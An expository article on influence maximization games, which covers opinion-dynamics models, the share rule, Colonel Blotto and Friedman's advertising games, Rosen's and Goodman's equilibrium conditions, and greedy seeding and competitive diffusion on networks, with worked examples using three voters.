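# Influence maximization games among competing influencers

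## The contest and its parts

An influence maximization game is a mathematical model of competition for public opinion. Several influencers, such as political parties, firms or campaign groups, each spend a limited budget on the members of a social network. The members then influence one another, and each influencer tries to win as large a share of their opinion as it can. The subject combines game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, with opinion dynamics, the study of how people's views change through contact with one another.

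Suppose that two parties, Red and Blue, compete for three voters, Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann and Cal each talk only with Ben. Red has 1 unit of money and Blue has half a unit, and each must divide its money among the voters before seeing the other's choice. Both parties have reason to favor Ben, because his beliefs reach the other two, but each further unit spent on the same voter has less effect than the one before. Each party's best plan therefore depends on the other's.

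Bastopcu, Etesami and Başar (2023), in *Online and Offline Dynamic Influence Maximization Games Over Social Networks*, describe the general contest with m influencers and n individuals. The opinion share x_ij is the fraction of individual i's opinion that favours influencer j, so each individual's shares add up to 1. Suppose Ann and Cal start evenly split between Red and Blue, and Ben starts with 0.4 for Red and 0.6 for Blue. Influencer j spends a nonnegative amount b_ij on individual i, and its total spending cannot exceed its budget B_j. Some versions also cap what it may spend on any one person. The influencers' spending shifts the individuals' opinions immediately. The individuals then talk for a time T, after which each influencer receives a payoff that depends on the final opinions.

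An opinion share can represent a probability as well as a degree of support. In *Marketing resource allocation in duopolies over social networks*, Varma, Morărescu and colleagues (2020) treat it as the chance that a consumer picks one firm's product over the other's. The share is only a number in either case, and *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), a study that uses language models as voters, notes that opinion models of this kind leave out the content of messages.

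### How people influence one another

In DeGroot's model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The psychologist John French proposed a special case in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized it in 1974. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) includes a three-person example that fits our voters. Ann's new opinion is half her own and half Ben's, Cal's is half his own and half Ben's, and Ben's is one third his own, one third Ann's and one third Cal's. If they keep updating this way, they end up agreeing on an opinion that is 2/7 Ann's starting opinion, 3/7 Ben's and 2/7 Cal's.

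Most influence games use a continuous-time version, which Robert Abelson introduced in 1964 and which later authors often also call DeGroot's. Opinions drift smoothly toward one another at rates given by the Laplacian matrix L. Off the diagonal, the entry in row i and column k is minus the rate at which i moves toward k, and each diagonal entry makes its row add up to zero. For Ann, Ben and Cal the rows are (1/2, −1/2, 0), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (0, −1/2, 1/2). The opinions at time T are the matrix e^(−LT) times the starting opinions. Row i of this matrix gives the weight of each person's starting opinion in i's opinion at time T.

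The sum of column i of the same matrix is the amount that i's starting opinion contributes to the total of everyone's final opinions. This sum is the influence weight ρ_i. For an influencer that cares only about the total, these weights are the only information about the network that matters, because its payoff is the sum, over all individuals i, of ρ_i times its share of i's opinion just after the spending. In the example, Ben's weight is 9/7 − (2/7)e^(−7T/6), and Ann and Cal each have a weight of 6/7 + (1/7)e^(−7T/6). When T = 0, they have no time to talk and all three weights equal 1. As T grows, Ben's weight rises toward 9/7, which is three times his 3/7 weight in the final agreement.

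The weights average 1 because each person's final opinion is a weighted average of starting opinions, which makes each row of e^(−LT) add up to 1. (The rows of L add up to 0, which means that a group already in agreement doesn't change its opinion.) The entries in all n rows add up to n, and each person's weight is the sum of one column, so the n weights also add up to n. Talk can therefore increase one person's weight only by reducing the weight of others. In a 15-person network that Varma and colleagues simulated, the weights ranged from 0.27 to 2.30 and added up to 15.

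A network can therefore also make no difference. If influence is equally strong in both directions along every tie, L is symmetric and every weight is exactly 1, however central a person looks in a drawing of the network. Ben's weight is higher because Ann gives him a half while he gives her only a third.

The continuous-time version of DeGroot's model ends in complete agreement whenever at least one person can reach everybody else through some chain of influence, but real communities seldom agree completely. Abelson asked what assumptions would produce a lasting split. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed that people keep some attachment to their initial opinions. In this model, as described in a recent survey, *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), each person has a fixed innate opinion and an expressed opinion that changes. At every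 step, person i's new expressed opinion is a_i times the average of the opinions i hears plus (1 − a_i) times i's innate opinion, where a_i, between 0 and 1, is i's susceptibility to others.

In this process too, a fixed matrix turns starting opinions into final ones. If everyone is at least partly attached to their starting opinion, this matrix is (I − AW)^(−1)(I − A), where W is the table of averaging weights, A is the diagonal matrix of susceptibilities and I is the identity matrix. Its column sums are again the influence weights. Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, divide these sums by n and call the result social power. The social powers add up to 1, so the influence weights average 1 here as well.

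| Process among the three voters | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot, T = 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| DeGroot, very long T | 0.86 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, all susceptibilities 1/2 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, Ann's 0, the others' 1/2 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the bottom row of the table, Ann stops listening and overtakes Ben, although the ties are the same. Her stubbornness gives her the advantage because her own opinion stays fixed while she continues to influence Ben's.

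Ann's stubbornness applies only to her friends, though. In *Scalable Equilibrium Computation in Multi-agent Influence Games on Networks*, Christia, Curry and colleagues (2021) study the contest with Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics, and in their model influencers spend money to change people's innate opinions. A party can therefore change Ann's innate opinion as easily as anyone else's, and the change lasts. The model assumes that people who ignore their friends still respond to advertising, but whether they do is an empirical question.

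### What spending buys

The share rule turns money into opinion. After the influencers spend, individual i's opinion share for influencer j is

(x_ij + b_ij) / (1 + b_i1 + b_i2 + … + b_im).

Suppose both parties put everything on Ben. Red's share of him becomes (0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56, and Blue's becomes 1.1 / 2.5 = 0.44. With the long-run DeGroot weights, Red gets 6/7 × 0.5 from Ann, the same from Cal, and 9/7 × 0.56 from Ben, for a total of about 1.577. Blue gets the remaining 1.423.

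The 1 in the denominator is the sum of the individual's initial shares. The fraction is thus influencer j's total support at i (its initial share plus its spending) divided by everyone's total support there. Initial opinions work like money already spent. Ben enters the contest as if Red had spent 0.4 on him and Blue 0.6. Economists call such an advantage a head start.

Without head starts, each party's share of Ben would be its spending divided by the total spending of both. If Blue spent nothing, Red could win all of Ben by spending 0.01, and if neither spent anything, the share would be 0/0. The standard equilibrium theorems require continuous payoffs, so they would not apply. The share rule avoids this jump because the head starts keep the denominator at 1 or above. If Red spends 0.01 on Ben and Blue spends nothing, Red's share rises only from 0.400 to 0.406.

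The same 1 fixes the unit of money. One unit of spending weighs as much as a person's entire initial opinion, so doubling every budget changes the result. If Red's spending on Ben doubles to 2 and Blue's to 1, Red's share rises from 0.56 to 0.60. As both amounts keep doubling, it approaches 2/3, which is Red's share of the total spending. Anyone applying the model therefore has to decide how many dollars make one unit.

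*Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) gives a reason to prefer this formula to others with the same general shape. The paper acknowledges that head starts have been open to the charge of being ad hoc, and derives the additive form from three requirements for contests with at least three contestants. A contestant's share must rise with its own effort. Dividing the prize among groups and then within each group must give the same result as dividing it directly. If two contestants shift effort between them, everyone else's share must stay the same. The last requirement is the demanding one here, because it implies that a third party's share would be the same whether Red or Blue had bought a given amount of advertising.

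### What counts as a solution

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If Blue puts its half unit on Ben, Red's best response is to spend about 0.64 on Ben and 0.18 each on Ann and Cal, which raises Red's payoff from 1.577 to 1.613. Blue would then want to move some of its money to Ann and Cal.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own, so that each strategy is a best response to the rest. In the example, Red spends about 0.186 on Ann, 0.629 on Ben and 0.186 on Cal, while Blue spends 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Red earns 1.6 and Blue 1.4, and neither can do better alone. (The formula behind these numbers belongs to the budget games of the 2010s.)

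The two payoffs add up to 3 whatever the parties do, so this is a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is a loss to the others. Etesami (2021) explains in *Open-Loop Equilibrium Strategies for Dynamic Influence Maximization Game Over Social Networks* that the total is constant because each individual has one unit of opinion to divide. The game that Varma and colleagues study is not constant-sum, because they subtract the cost of advertising from each firm's revenue, and the total therefore depends on how much the firms spend.

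Many results in this field rely on a player's payoff being concave in its own spending and convex in its rivals' spending. A function is concave if a straight line between two points of its graph never rises above the graph, as happens when returns fall. If Blue spends nothing on Ben and Red spends 0, 1 and then 2, Red's share goes from 0.4 to 0.7 to 0.8. A function is convex if the line never drops below the graph. If Red spends nothing and Blue spends 0, 1 and then 2, Red's share falls from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.13, so Blue's early spending reduces it the most. Christia and colleagues identify this combination of concavity and convexity as their main technical insight.

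Concavity also affects whether an influencer should randomize. A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as half a unit on Ann and half on Ben. A mixed strategy is a random draw, such as a coin toss between everything on Ann and everything on Ben. With Blue's money on Ben, Red earns 1.496 on average from the coin toss and 1.579 from the even split. When payoffs are concave, splitting the money always does at least as well as randomizing. An influencer that must choose whole individuals cannot split, and may have to randomize to stay unpredictable.

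Christia and colleagues ask separately whether an equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether anyone can find it efficiently, because a yes to one question does not settle the others. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomize. But a marketing department wants a plan it can carry out, so it matters more here whether there is a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes. Rosen's theorem of 1965 guarantees one when payoffs are continuous and concave in each player's own spending.

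A game is harder to predict when it has more than one equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on an unmarked road have two pure equilibria, both keeping left and both keeping right, and the theory does not determine which they will choose. Two influencers in a constant-sum game do not have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy of one is a best response to any equilibrium strategy of the other. This is not guaranteed with three or more influencers, so if they aim at different equilibria, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium.

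A proof that an equilibrium exists may not show how to find it, and in a network of a million people each influencer must choose a million amounts. Etesami reports that in one family of games where influencers pick individuals instead of dividing money, even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

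## Advertising contests before networks, 1921 to 1980

The earliest models of dividing a budget against a rival had no network. The targets were hills or sales regions that had no effect on one another. Some models gave each target to the higher spender, and others split it between the rivals in proportion to their spending. Players usually have to randomize in the winner-take-all models, while in the proportional models each player has a definite best plan.

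### The higher spender takes everything

The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed the winner-take-all game in 1921. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a research memorandum for the US Air Force, gave it a military setting. Colonel Blotto and an enemy send forces to a set of hills at the same time, and whoever sends more to a hill takes it, however small the margin.

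Suppose Red and Blue each have 1 unit to divide among three equally valuable targets. If Red spends a third on each, Blue can give up one target, spend a half on each of the others and win both. Blue can win two targets against any division Red chooses, by spending nothing on the target where Red spent most and adding half of that amount to what Red spent on each of the other two. Blue's total is still 1. Red can do the same to any division Blue chooses. In a pure equilibrium, each would therefore have to win at least two of the three targets, which is impossible.

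A mixed equilibrium does exist. Suppose Red randomizes so that its spending on each target, taken alone, is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 2/3. If Blue spends q on a target, it wins that target with probability 3q/2, up to a maximum of 1. However Blue divides its budget of 1, it therefore wins at most 3/2 targets on average. If Blue randomizes the same way, Red also wins at most 3/2 on average, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

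Red's three random amounts must always add up to exactly 1, a difficulty that Gross and Wagner solve with geometry. They inscribe a circle in an equilateral triangle and build a hemisphere on the circle. Red picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface, projects it straight down into the triangle, and spends on each target in proportion to the projected point's distance from a side, using a different side for each target. The three distances always add up to the triangle's height, which represents the budget. Each distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and the circle's diameter, which is two thirds of the height, because slices of equal thickness cut from a sphere have equal surface area.

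This equilibrium is one of many. Gross and Wagner replaced the hemisphere with a hexagon, then with six smaller hexagons, and so on toward a snowflake that covers almost no area, and every version is optimal. They believed that all the solutions have the same uniform distribution on each target, but could not prove it. They also found that if the budgets are equal and one of three targets is worth more than the other two together, neither side needs to randomize, and both should put everything on that target.

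Accounts differ on which early works solved which cases of the game. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Borel's 1921 paper with the solution for three equal targets. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) dates that solution to a 1938 work by Borel and Jean Ville. Paarporn and Marden also describe the 1950 memorandum as a solution for two targets. It does solve that case for any budgets, but it also solves the game with equal budgets for three targets of any values and for any larger number of equal targets.

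The case of unequal budgets and three or more targets remained unsolved until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson published *The Colonel Blotto game*. The paper first finds the right distribution of spending for each target, then joins these distributions into a strategy that stays within the budget. Suppose Red has 1 unit and Blue has 0.8, again with three equal targets. Red's spending on each target is uniform between 0 and 2/3, as before. Blue spends nothing on a given target with probability 0.2, and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution. On average Blue wins 1.2 targets and Red 1.8. The poorer side funds fewer targets at a time, and its rival cannot know which ones it has skipped.

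### Friedman's proportional split

Advertisers would find it awkward to follow advice to randomize. Friedman (1958) took up the problem while working at M&M's Candies in New Jersey. *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* sets out several models for dividing advertising among areas and media. In the model that later authors used most, two firms split each area's sales in proportion to what they spend there.

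Write p_i for Red's spending on target i and q_i for Blue's, P and Q for their budgets, v_i for the target's value to both of them and V for the total value. Red's payoff is the sum over all targets of

v_i p_i / (p_i + q_i).

Spending more on target i raises this payoff at the rate v_i q_i / (p_i + q_i)². The rate falls as p_i rises, because the second derivative, −2 v_i q_i / (p_i + q_i)³, is negative whenever Blue spends something on the target. Red should therefore move money from targets with a low rate to targets with a high one until the rates are equal.

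In an equilibrium both firms spend on every target. If neither spent anything on some target, either could take all of it for a cent. If only Red spent there, Red could halve its spending, still keep the whole target, and use the savings where Blue competes. Both firms' rates must then be equal across targets, which gives two conditions for some constants λ and μ:

v_i q_i / (p_i + q_i)² = λ and v_i p_i / (p_i + q_i)² = μ.

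Dividing the first condition by the second gives q_i / p_i = λ/μ, so the ratio of Blue's spending to Red's is the same on every target. It must then equal Q/P, the ratio of the budgets. Putting q_i = (Q/P) p_i back into the first condition leaves p_i proportional to v_i. Since each budget has to add up, the only possible equilibrium is

p_i = P v_i / V and q_i = Q v_i / V.

Each firm divides its budget among the targets in proportion to their value, so the richer firm wins the same fraction of every target, P/(P + Q), where P is its budget and Q is its rival's. This allocation is an equilibrium because each firm's payoff is concave in its own spending, which makes equal marginal returns across targets enough for a best response.

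If the targets are Ann, Ben and Cal, with their long-run influence weights as values, Red spends 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 of its one-unit budget on them, and Blue spends half as much on each. Red wins 2 of the 3 units of opinion, compared with 1.6 under the share rule, which also counts the voters' starting opinions. The proportional split also gives a poorer rival a higher payoff than Blotto's rule does. With budgets of 1 for Red and 0.8 for Blue and three equal targets, Blue's payoff is 1.33 under the proportional split and 1.2 under Blotto's rule.

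Friedman also gave a formula for the best response to any spending by the rival. As Masucci and Silva (2015), in *Defensive Resource Allocation in Social Networks*, restate it before applying it to customers who influence one another, Red should spend

p_i = (P + Q) √(v_i q_i) / (√(v_1 q_1) + … + √(v_n q_n)) − q_i.

The formula can produce negative amounts. If three targets are worth 1 each, Blue spends 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on them, and Red has only 0.2, the formula gives about −0.08 for Red's spending on the first target. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, describe the correct procedure as water-filling. Red spends first on the target with the highest rate of return, then adds other targets as that rate falls to theirs. In this example, Red spends nothing on the first target and 0.1 on each of the others.

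The derivation depends on the firms assigning the same values to the targets, or values that differ only by a common factor. If every target is worth twice as much to Red as to Blue, the same equilibrium holds, because doubling Red's payoff doesn't change its choices. If Red cares more about one region and Blue about another, proportional spending is no longer an equilibrium in general. Liu and colleagues cite an example from other researchers in which such a game has more than one pure equilibrium.

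### Rosen's theorems

Friedman's proof depends on a formula that can be solved by hand. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, replaced such calculations with general conditions. Let player j choose a strategy s_j, which may be a long list of amounts, and let u_j be its payoff, which depends on everyone's strategies s = (s_1, …, s_m). The game is concave if each u_j is continuous in s and concave in s_j. Each player's set of strategies must also be convex, so that it contains every mixture of two strategies in it, and compact, meaning closed and bounded. The set of ways to spend at most a given budget is both. (Rosen also allowed one player's choices to restrict another's, which influence games seldom need.)

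Every such game has a pure equilibrium. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) gives the usual short proof, which considers each player's best responses to a set of strategies s. At least one best response exists, because a continuous function has a maximum on a compact set. Any weighted average of two best responses is also a best response, because the payoff is concave. If s converges to a limit and the best responses to it converge too, their limit is a best response to the limit of s. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some s is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

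This argument fails at its second step for Blotto's game, which also lacks continuity. If Red spends a third on each target, Blue wins two targets with either (0, 1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, 0, 1/2), but the average of these replies, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), wins only one.

When each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own choice, playing the average of several choices always beats randomizing among them, as *Concave Pro-rata Games* (2023) shows for a related class of games. Every equilibrium is therefore pure, but there may be more than one. For example, suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each loses the square of the difference between the two numbers. Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own number, and every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium.

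To exclude such cases, Rosen looks at all the players' marginal payoffs together. Choose a positive weight w_j for each player, and let g(s) be the list made up of w_1 times the gradient of u_1 in s_1, then w_2 times the gradient of u_2 in s_2, and so on. (A gradient lists the rates at which a payoff rises with each part of a strategy.) The game is diagonally strictly concave if, for some choice of positive weights and every two different sets of strategies s and t,

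(t − s) · (g(t) − g(s)) < 0.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. With one player, this condition is ordinary strict concavity, which means that the marginal payoff in any direction falls as the player moves in that direction. With several players, one player's marginal payoff may rise during a joint move if the weighted total falls.

A diagonally strictly concave game has at most one equilibrium. Suppose that s and t are two. At s, player j cannot gain by moving toward t_j, so the gradient of u_j at s, multiplied by (t_j − s_j), is at most 0. At t, it cannot gain by moving back toward s_j, which gives a second inequality of the same kind. Multiply both by w_j and add them over all players. The result is

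(t − s) · (g(t) − g(s)) ≥ 0,

which contradicts the condition.

Checking every pair s and t is rarely practical, so Rosen offers a test that uses second derivatives. Let G be the Jacobian of g, the matrix of rates at which each weighted marginal payoff changes with each part of each strategy. A matrix M is negative definite if d · Md is negative for every nonzero vector d. The game is diagonally strictly concave if G + Gᵀ is negative definite at every s, where Gᵀ is the transpose of G. To see why, let d = t − s and move in a straight line from s to t. The total change in d · g is the average of d · Gd over the line. This is half the average of d · (G + Gᵀ)d, so it is negative.

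In the game of matching numbers, equal weights of 1 give

| G + Gᵀ | Player 1's number | Player 2's number |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's number | −4 | 4 |
| Player 2's number | 4 | −4 |

When both players raise their numbers together, d = (1, 1) and d · (G + Gᵀ)d = 0, so the test fails in the direction that leads from one equilibrium to another. It also fails with any other choice of weights.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, apply it to two bidders who share a good in proportion to their bids and pay what they bid. This game is known to have only one equilibrium. With equal weights of 1, G + Gᵀ has −4q/(p + q)³ and −4p/(p + q)³ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where p and q are the bids. This matrix is negative definite when both bids are positive, but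 not when one is zero, and Altman and colleagues show that no other weights make it negative definite in that case.

They leave open whether diagonal strict concavity itself holds in the simplest version of this game. It fails at the edge, where one bidder bids 0. The other bidder then gets the whole good whether it bids 1 or 2, so its marginal share is 0 at both points and the expression in Rosen's condition is 0 instead of negative. Altman and colleagues prove uniqueness with a modified condition that measures each bid as a fraction of the total.

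Under Rosen's condition, if each player keeps adjusting its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff, at a speed set by its weight, the players approach the unique equilibrium from any starting point. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018), in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, prove convergence for players who know far less. Each player chooses a single number, such as a price or level of effort, and observes only its own payoff. It tries a small random change, then moves in whichever direction raised its payoff. Under Rosen's condition, with bounded strategies, this process reaches the unique equilibrium with probability one.

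### Goodman's shortcut

Rosen's matrix mixes the effects of every player's strategy on every other player's marginal payoff, so it can be hard to check. Goodman (1980), in *A Note on Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points*, gave a simpler sufficient condition on a single page of *Econometrica*. Some later papers date the note to 1965, but that is the year of Rosen's article, which has almost the same title. Goodman's condition has three parts:

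- Each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own strategy.
- Each player's payoff is convex in the other players' strategies taken together.
- For some positive weights w_j, the weighted sum of all the payoffs is concave in everyone's strategies taken together.

The proof compares Rosen's matrix with matrices of second derivatives, called Hessians. Let H be the Hessian of the weighted sum w_1 u_1 + … + w_m u_m. Let D contain, for each player j, the Hessian of w_j u_j in j's own strategy, placed in j's block on the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. Let C_j be the Hessian of w_j u_j in the other players' strategies, with zeros in every row and column that belongs to j. Then

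G + Gᵀ = H + D − (C_1 + … + C_m).

This can be checked block by block. For two different players k and l, the corresponding block of H contains the mixed second derivatives of every player's weighted payoff with respect to s_k and s_l. Subtracting the C matrices removes the contributions of everyone except k and l. D is zero in this block, so only the contributions from w_k u_k and w_l u_l remain, and these are the corresponding entries of G and Gᵀ.

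In player k's diagonal block, H again contains every player's second derivatives, here with respect to s_k alone. Subtracting the C matrices leaves only player k's second derivative, and adding D gives a second copy of it. G and Gᵀ contain one copy each, so the two sides are equal.

The weighted sum is concave, so d · Hd is never positive. Payoffs are convex in rivals' strategies, so d · C_j d is never negative, and subtracting it cannot raise the total. If each payoff's Hessian in the player's own strategy is negative definite, d · Dd is negative for every nonzero d. The total is then negative definite, as Rosen's test requires.

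There is a small gap between this proof and the condition as stated. A strictly concave function can have a second derivative of 0 at some point, as −x⁴ does at x = 0, so D need not be negative definite everywhere. An argument with first derivatives closes the gap. Let F(s, t) be the weighted sum of what the players would gain if each switched alone from s_j to t_j while the others stayed at s. Goodman's three conditions make F strictly concave in t and convex in s, and F is 0 when s = t. A strictly concave function lies below its tangents and a convex one lies on or above them, so for different s and t

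g(t) · (t − s) ≤ F(s, t) < g(s) · (t − s).

Comparing the two ends gives Rosen's condition directly, and strict concavity is enough after all.

Bervoets and colleagues point out that Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz had already made an assumption related to Goodman's condition in their 1960 study of concave-convex games. Bervoets and colleagues show that the strict version of that assumption also implies Rosen's condition.

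A two-player constant-sum game meets the condition if each player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own strategy. The other requirements then hold automatically, because the sum of the payoffs is constant and therefore concave, and a payoff that is concave in one player's strategy makes the other player's payoff convex in it. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) treats a uniqueness condition of this kind as less demanding than Rosen's test, on the ground that the test restricts the mixed second derivatives. In these games, however, the two players' mixed derivatives cancel when the weights are equal, so the restriction disappears.

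Friedman's game satisfies Goodman's condition wherever both firms spend something on every target. Goodman's weights also show why the firms must agree about the targets' relative values. If every target is worth twice as much to Red as to Blue, giving Red half of Blue's weight makes the weighted sum constant again. If Red cares more about one region and Blue about another, no pair of weights makes the sum constant in both regions. In at least one of them, the sum is convex in one firm's spending, so a single equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. Later work on influence games with the share rule used the same condition for any number of influencers.

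### How sharply spending can decide

Blotto's rule and Friedman's are two members of one family, in which Red's share of a target is

p^k / (p^k + q^k).

At k = 1 this is Friedman's proportional split. As k grows, a small lead in spending counts for more, and the rule approaches Blotto's. Liu and colleagues note that a pure equilibrium is not always guaranteed in this family. Cortes-Corrales and Gorny (2018), in *Generalising Conflict Networks*, require that the function turning spending into strength, here p^k, not be too convex. Red's share has falling returns at a given p and q only when (k − 1)q^k is less than (k + 1)p^k. This holds for all positive spending when k is at most 1 but fails for small p when k is above 1, so the first dollars spent on a contested target then have rising returns.

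In the example with three equal targets and budgets of 1, Blue can again abandon the target where Red spent most. On each of the other two, Blue matches Red's spending and adds half of what Red spent on the abandoned target. Blue then spends at least one and a half times as much as Red on both, and its share of each is at least 1.5^k / (1 + 1.5^k). At k = 3 this is 0.77, so Blue earns at least 1.54 out of 3. Red could respond the same way to any plan of Blue's, so in a pure equilibrium both would have to earn more than half the total, which is impossible. No pure equilibrium exists, even though the division is as smooth as Friedman's. The same argument works for every k above about 2.71.

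A smooth division therefore makes pure equilibria possible, but guarantees them only if returns diminish from the first dollar. The share rule used in influence games meets this requirement because it has k = 1 and no jump at zero spending.

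## Choosing whom to target, 2003 to 2018

Firms in Friedman's model could divide their budgets as finely as they liked, but a firm that gives free phones to a few people, hoping others will copy them, has to decide for each person whether that person gets one. Computer scientists first studied this choice for a single firm and then added rivals.

### One influencer

In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) asked which k people a firm should choose so that its product eventually spreads to as many others as possible. In one of their models, each new adopter has one chance to persuade each friend, and succeeds with a probability that depends on the pair.

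Finding the best k people is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Suppose each candidate has a fixed list of followers who always copy them, and nobody else copies anyone. Deciding whether k candidates can reach everyone is then the set-cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

A natural shortcut is greedy choice, in which the firm picks the person who brings the most expected adopters, then the person who adds the most to those, and so on. This can miss the best answer. If candidate A reaches people 1, 2, 3 and 4, B reaches 1, 2 and 5, and C reaches 3, 4 and 6, a greedy firm with two choices picks A first and reaches only five people, while B and C together would reach six.

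Kempe and colleagues showed that greedy choice achieves at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible spread. (The firm usually has to estimate the expected spread by simulation, which can lower the guarantee slightly.) The result depends on falling marginal gains, a property called submodularity. Let f(S) be the expected number of adopters if the firm starts with the set of people S. The function f is submodular if

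f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y)

whenever Y contains everyone in X and x is outside Y. A new person therefore adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. To see why this holds here, imagine tossing the coin for every pair of friends in advance. The tosses fix the list of people whom each person would reach, and the firm wins everyone who is on at least one chosen person's list. Anyone whom x adds to the larger set is also new to the smaller one. Averaging over all possible tosses preserves the inequality.

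To derive the 63%, let S* be a best set of k people and S_i the first i greedy choices. Adding all of S* to S_i would bring the spread to at least f(S*). By submodularity, the gain is at most the sum of what each person in S* would add to S_i alone, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap f(S*) − f(S_i). The next greedy choice closes at least as much. Each choice therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k choices the remaining fraction is at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which is less than 1/e. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of f(S*).

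This guarantee can fail when there is a rival. In *Threshold models for competitive influence in social networks*, Borodin, Filmus and Oren (2010) added competitors to a model in which people adopt a product once enough of their contacts have, and showed that the original greedy approach no longer works. Even when the greedy approach gives Red a good response to Blue's targets, Blue may then want to change them.

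### Rivals who cancel each other out

*A Note on Competitive Diffusion Through Social Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) introduced a game in which influencers simultaneously choose one individual each. At every step, an undecided person adopts an influencer's product if at least one of their friends has adopted it and none have adopted a rival's. Anyone whom two influencers choose at the start or reach at the same step adopts neither product and leaves the game, which can also stop products from spreading through them to others. Adopters never switch, and each influencer's payoff is its number of adopters.

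Suppose that Red, Blue and a third party, Green, compete for six people who stand in a line, numbered 1 to 6, and that each person knows only their neighbors. The table gives each party's target and, in brackets, the number of people it wins.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 (2) | 3 (1) | 4 (3) |
| Blue moves | 2 (2) | 5 (2) | 4 (1) |
| Red moves | 3 (3) | 5 (2) | 4 (1) |
| Green moves | 3 (1) | 5 (2) | 2 (2) |
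| Blue moves | 3 (1) | 4 (3) | 2 (2) |

Every move is a best response. At the end, the parties again occupy positions 2, 3 and 4, but in a different order. Two more such rounds return each party to its starting position.

Bulteau, Froese and Talmon (2014) prove in *Multi-Player Diffusion Games on Graph Classes* that no other choice of targets is stable either. Two influencers with the same target win nothing, so either gains by moving to a free person. If the three targets are consecutive, the middle influencer wins one person and can win two by jumping to a side with at least two people beyond the outer target. If there is a gap beside the middle target, the outer influencer on that side gains by moving next to the middle target. The proof covers every line of six or more people. Lines of five or fewer have an equilibrium, and so does a line of any length with any number of influencers other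 than three. Two influencers, for example, settle next to each other in the middle. Three influencers also have no pure equilibrium on a rectangular grid at least five people wide and five long.

### Networks of small diameter

Alon and colleagues looked for a property of the network that would guarantee a pure equilibrium. They studied the diameter, which is the largest number of steps between any two people, and stated that a diameter of at most two is enough. They reasoned that in such a network all the influencers reach the more distant people at the same moment, so none of them wins those people. Each influencer would then win only its target and those of the target's friends who do not know a rival's target.

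Their proof gives each choice of targets a score. With m influencers, the score is m times the number of people who are targets or friends of targets, plus the number of pairs of influencers whose targets know each other. A profitable move either reaches at least one more person, which adds at least m to the score and removes at most m − 1 pairs, or reaches the same number of people and adds a pair. Every profitable move therefore raises the score, and since the score cannot rise forever, the moves must end in an equilibrium.

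A network of five people shows the error. Dan and Eve are friends, and both know Flo. Dan also knows Gus, and Hal knows Flo and Gus. Nobody is more than two steps from anyone else. Red targets Dan and Blue targets Eve. At the next step, Red and Blue both reach Flo, so she drops out, while Gus adopts Red's product. Hal is two steps from both targets, but Blue's only two-step route to him runs through Flo, who has dropped out. Red therefore wins Hal at the following step, although the proof requires him to drop out.

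The theorem is also false. *A comment on pure-strategy Nash equilibria in competitive diffusion games* (Takehara, Hachimori and Shigeno, 2012) gave a network of diameter two with no pure equilibrium. According to Bulteau and colleagues, the counterexample has nine people and needs only two influencers. Alon and colleagues accepted it in an erratum and offered two repairs. One strengthens the condition by requiring the diameter to stay at most two after any m − 1 people and all their friends are removed. The other changes the rules so that people who drop out make their undecided friends drop out too, in which case Hal would drop out, as the proof requires.

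A gentler rule for ties also restores the result for two influencers. In *Pure-strategy Nash equilibria on competitive diffusion games* (Enomoto, Hachimori and colleagues, 2015), influencers split equally anyone who is equally close to their targets. At diameter two, it is then an equilibrium for both to target the person with the most friends. If Red moves to someone else, the two still split everyone who knows neither target, so Red's lead over Blue is its new target's friend count minus that of Blue's target, which is never positive. With three or more influencers, an equilibrium is not guaranteed even under this rule.

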